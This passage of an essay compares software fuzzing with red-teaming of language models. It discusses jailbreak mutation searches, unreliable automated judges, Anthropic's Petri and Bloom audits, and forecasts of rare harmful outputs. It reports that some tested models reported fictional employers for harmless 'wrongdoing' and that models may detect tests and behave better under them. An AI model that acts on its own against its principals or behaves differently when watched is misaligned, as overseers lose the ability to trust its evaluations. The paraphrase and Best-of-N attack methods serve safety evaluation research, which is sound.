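| Change third person to first | 1 | 0 |

A candidate could fail validation in two ways. In 159 cases the mutation had removed the seed's harmful intent from the request, so answering it was not a failure. The researchers disagreed about the intent in another 18. That left 135 in which the intent was intact or unclear, and for these the researchers checked whether the response fulfilled the request. In 94 cases it did not, and the classifiers had been wrong. Another 22 were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them.

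Fuzzing for crashes needs neither check, because a program should not crash on any input, however garbled. Mutating a prompt, however, can change its meaning so that it no longer tests what it was meant to test.

The automatic checks on the mutated prompts were not especially bad, since people found that 89.3% of a separate sample of 150 had kept their harmful intent. Only 28.2% of the 312 candidate failures had kept it. Models answer harmless requests, so a mutation that removes the harm is likely to look like a failure. If the sample is representative, about 365 of the 3,417 eligible pairs of model and prompt had lost their harmful intent or left it in doubt. Around 60% of those became candidates, compared with about 3% of the rest. A search for failures can therefore return mostly broken tests even when most of the tests it runs are sound.

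Replaying an input can confirm a crash, but it doesn't show that a classifier's label is correct. When Moshood and colleagues ran the candidate prompts four more times, the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the responses as compliant, but in most cases the label did not correspond to a real failure.

The 19 confirmed failures still matter because both models had refused more than 95% of the unmodified seeds, so an ordinary benchmark run would have made them look close to safe. Small changes in wording got real compliance on 11 of the 167 eligible model-seed pairs. Moshood and colleagues also matched the failures to statements in the system cards. The failures contradicted six of the nine statements that could be tested by whether the model refused.

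The evidence against the six claims is weaker than it sounds. Only one confirmed failure concerned mental health, so all four contradicted claims in that area must rest on a single response from Claude Opus 4.8. The contradicted claim about bias also rests on one response, and that claim was originally made about a specific question-answering benchmark. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, but the refutation then depends heavily on the people who judged the response. Those people agreed moderately, scoring 0.557 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they examined only the responses that the classifiers had flagged, so the prompts may have caused more than the 19 confirmed failures.

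### How far judges can be trusted

Other studies suggest that the 6.1% was not just bad luck with three classifiers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper appears to have swapped the two percentages). The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between them was weak evidence that they were right, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

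This is a harsh test because it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) included them in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, which ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator considered real failures.

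Disagreements between automated judges can reverse a comparison between models. One judge put the attack's success rate at 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The second judge had flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a larger reversal, in which a rule-based judge scored one jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

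Part of the trouble is that judges use different criteria. Some check whether the model complied with the request, and others check whether the result could hurt anyone. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The human labels in these studies also differ. The Munich and Montréal group counted instructions that would fail in practice, as long as the response was an attempt to comply. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

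A small error rate also becomes a large one when a search makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of 10,000 attempts. Against a model that never produces anything harmful, the chance of no false alarm is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

so the attack almost always "succeeds". *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack of this kind, called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

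### Agents that hold a conversation

Mutation changes a prompt without regard to what the target might say next. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, instead has a model called the auditor hold a whole conversation with the target. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. The auditor invents a user and a setting, sends messages, and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool. A judge then scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, in which a conversation runs for up to 30 turns by default and the judge has 38 scoring scales.

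Because the auditor chooses each message based on the last reply, it can find failures that emerge only after several exchanges. When the target resists, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. AFL also builds on partial successes, but it uses a fixed rule to decide what to keep, whereas Petri relies on the auditor's judgement. Petri's results therefore depend partly on which model is the auditor.

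The oracle problem remains, because a judge can flag a behavior but someone still has to work out what kind of failure it is. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 situations, some targets tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. Anthropic found that they sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

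A companion tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios to measure how often a given behaviour occurs. The scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so again the result is not its rate in ordinary use. To check the judge, Anthropic scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared these scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, at 0.23. Forty transcripts is a small sample, but the spread shows that Bloom's results depend heavily on which model is used as the judge.

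Unlike the Unix utilities that Miller's students tested, a language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the test situations more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The researchers had tuned the changes against awareness that models state openly, and had no firm evidence of the effect on unstated awareness. The changes also placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and among more mundane material. Some targets overlooked it as a result, so better scores did not always reflect better behavior.

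In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would regard the tool's results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on that can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

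## Statistical theory and the long record: what a search that finds nothing shows

No number of harmless answers can prove that a model never gives a harmful one, though a single harmful answer would disprove it. The same is true of programs and crashes, which is a practical problem for people who certify products. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls meeting a company that sold a fuzzer for the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no limit on residual risk, the chance that failures remain after a search has found none. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

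Some computer scientists doubted that testing a program could provide good evidence about inputs nobody had tried. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, so similar loads have similar effects. But a program can handle one input correctly and crash on another that differs by a single character.

### Counting species

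Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) gets around this objection with methods from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how much they have missed without assuming that rare species resemble common ones. *STADS* treats each test input as a trapped insect and the target's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the insect's species. Most of the information comes from rare species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all.

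The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this exact:

U ≈ f₁ / n

Here *U* is the probability that the next input produces a new behaviour, *n* is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If a million inputs have produced 20 behaviours that were each seen exactly once, *U* is 20/1,000,000, or about one new behaviour per 50,000 further inputs.

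If a fuzzer draws every input independently from the same source, the order doesn't matter, and each of the *n* inputs was equally likely to come last. The last input is a discovery only if no other input produced the same behaviour, and that is true of exactly f₁ of the inputs. The chance that the last input was a discovery is therefore f₁/*n*, and the chance for the next input should be about the same.

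Böhme connects new behaviour to errors by counting a crash as a behaviour of its own. If nothing has crashed so far, the first crash would be a new behaviour, so its probability cannot exceed *U*. In the example, it is at most about one in 50,000 per input, and probably much lower, since most new behaviours are harmless.

Böhme tried this out by running AFL for a week on djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images:

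| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Between 12 and 24 hours into the search, AFL's chance of finding a new path fell about ninefold, by the Good-Turing estimate. But the time since the last new path, which AFL's standard display includes, made the search look more productive at 24 hours than at 12. Böhme advised continuing at 12 hours and probably stopping at 24.

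The rest of the week supports this advice only in part. After 24 hours, a related formula, designed as a lower bound, implied that AFL could reach about 5,200 paths in total. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes. The Good-Turing estimate did better. It implied one new path per 1.3 million inputs, with the rate still falling, and over the next six days AFL found roughly one per 2.8 million.

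### Whose inputs the estimate covers

The estimate applies only to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate. The program described earlier checks four bytes one after another and crashes if all four are right. A blind fuzzer that sends it a billion random inputs has a 79% chance of never triggering the crash. If it never does, it will have got exactly three bytes right about 60 times, so almost certainly no behaviour will have occurred just once, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. That is nearly correct for the blind fuzzer, whose true chance of triggering the crash is one in 4.3 billion per input, but a guided fuzzer would find the crash in about 4,096 tries.

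Böhme acknowledges that the estimate covers only failures that the oracle recognises and the fuzzer can trigger. If a fuzzer for Android apps cannot simulate a low battery, for example, the estimate leaves out every flaw that appears only when the battery is low. An assessor can use the estimate to gauge the chance that an attacker will find something the assessor missed, but only if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer, and a defender can rarely count on either condition.

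### Adaptive search

Coverage-guided fuzzing also undermines the argument about order. AFL's corpus grows as it runs, so its inputs in the tenth hour come from a different source than those in the first. To see how much this matters, Böhme ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run, or 8.2 months of computing in total. The programs ranged from a parser with 44,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network analyser with 3.5 million.

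For any one program, the risk estimates from the ten runs agreed to within a factor of ten, while estimates for different programs differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Estimates of the number of reachable paths were often far off in the first few hours but improved as the runs went on.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the risk estimates were right, and the trial had no independent measure of the true risk. A plateau can also be misleading. In the trial, one run on an image library levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 near the end. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", an exact value that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it.

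Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided (greybox) campaigns, because the chance of hitting a given error rises as the corpus improves. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough may need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

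For blind fuzzing, the error goes the other way, and the estimate can be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) points out that testers usually count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and that one input exercises many pieces. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces exercised exactly once (f₁) jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate f₁/n of 10.21, which cannot be a probability.

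Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that exercised at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. This is closer to the original argument, which counted the inputs that would have been discoveries. On real programs, it cut the median error to a fifth.

It is still unclear whether estimates for guided fuzzing become reliable late in a campaign. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test one proposed signal of this reliability, the moment when f₁ equals the number of behaviours seen exactly twice.

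### The cost of the next bug

More fuzzing lowers the residual risk, but each further bug takes more computation to find than the last. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If each extra bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten extra bugs require 1,024 times as many.

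Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose Google fuzzes on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then switches to 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

This would reassure a large company, but it rests on a long extrapolation. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by compressing the time scale of recorded runs, assuming that machines could share their results without overhead. They counted known vulnerabilities in only 25 programs, and for those counts they simulated at most 256 times the computing power. The rule also assumes that the attacker uses the same fuzzer as the defender.

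### Rare failures in language models

A language model can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, so even a prompt that has passed a test may fail later. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per query. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000 ≈ 0.1% in 1,000 tests, and

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63% in a million uses.

The developer would almost certainly find no failures in testing, but the public would probably see one. Even at a much higher failure rate of 0.3%, 1,000 tests would find no failures about 5% of the time.

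In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every response is a refusal. A query that produces the behaviour once in 3,000 tries is much more likely to cause a failure than one that produces it once in 9 million, though both would probably pass an ordinary test.

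Their forecast uses the most dangerous queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that −ln Q(n) should shrink as a power of *n*. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the fit shows −ln Q(n) halving with every tenfold increase in *n*:

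| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably find nothing in this case, but the worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer about one time in seven.

To check the method, the group had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular sentence of instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

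Across all the test sizes, only 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give a developer false confidence.

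One fixed sentence is a crude proxy for harmful advice, since a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But sampling full responses takes a lot of compute when failures are rare.

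*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It alters the model's internal activations to make a version that misbehaves more often, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000. In 500 samples the answer appears about 250 times, and 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct 1/10,000. The original model would probably not have produced it once in 500 samples. In the paper's experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

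Angell and colleagues also show how little a single response reveals. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one response per request to 74% with 10,000. Some of that 74% may be the judge's false alarms, which add up over so many responses. But the judge cannot have been wildly unreliable, since the same procedure gave only 17.9% for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

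### Random users and adaptive attackers

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on reworded requests, which they divided at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. Rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets, which makes prediction about as easy as it can be. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets from the same pool, and note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

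An attacker can gain a lot by rewording a request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary paraphrases, and the most effective one raised the chance to 19%. An attacker would need about a million tries on average with the original wording, but only about five with that paraphrase. A forecast can therefore be accurate for users who phrase their requests at random and still be of little use for predicting the success of an attacker who tries several versions and keeps the best.

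Developers can also search for the worst prompts themselves, as they do with the red-teaming tools. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or may miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Its results are better evidence of what attackers might find than of what ordinary users might encounter, but only for attackers who search in a similar way.

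### Flaws in heavily fuzzed programs

The largest record of what continuous fuzzing can find comes from Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software. Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for over three years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

OSS-Fuzz tests SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's security research team, reported that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite that neither OSS-Fuzz nor SQLite's own tests had caught. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers had given the agent a recently patched vulnerability and asked it to look for something similar in recent changes to the code.

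The code had not yet been released, so the years of fuzzing before anyone wrote it are a poor test of whether fuzzing could find the flaw. A better test is the researchers' own attempt to find it by fuzzing, which failed after 150 CPU-hours. SC Media reports that they blamed the harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the target, and said AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite. A saturated fuzzer finds almost nothing new, so the estimated residual risk is low. Big Sleep still found the flaw because it searched differently, by reading code and comparing it with a known bug.

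AI can also extend what a fuzzer can reach. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using language models to write new harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, which uncovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a cryptography library used across the internet. Running the old harnesses for longer would not have found the flaw, because finding it required a change in what the fuzzer could test.

### Design or search

Since a search that finds no failures proves so little, safety may have to come from the design instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He contrasted "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, with a "security mindset", which means looking for a design that is safe for a simple reason and depends on as few assumptions as possible.

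His example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid engineer tries to protect the file from theft. A better engineer stores only hashes, scrambled versions from which it is hard to recover the passwords, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Fuzzing followed by patching looks much like ordinary paranoia, even if a machine can generate far more attacks than a person can. Each patch removes one failure but leaves the design's assumptions unchanged.

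But those assumptions can be wrong, and designers often fail to notice. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain platform. Researchers had formally proved that the protocol was cryptographically sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation, which the proof did not cover. Search is useful here because it tests the finished system, including the parts the designer assumed were correct.

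Yudkowsky is right that search cannot supply the missing design. A fuzzer might reveal that a password file is exposed, but someone still has to think of hashing the passwords. This is harder with a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can list the assumptions its safety depends on. A harmful answer shows developers that training failed on that prompt, but usually not why it failed or which other prompts would fail for the same reason.
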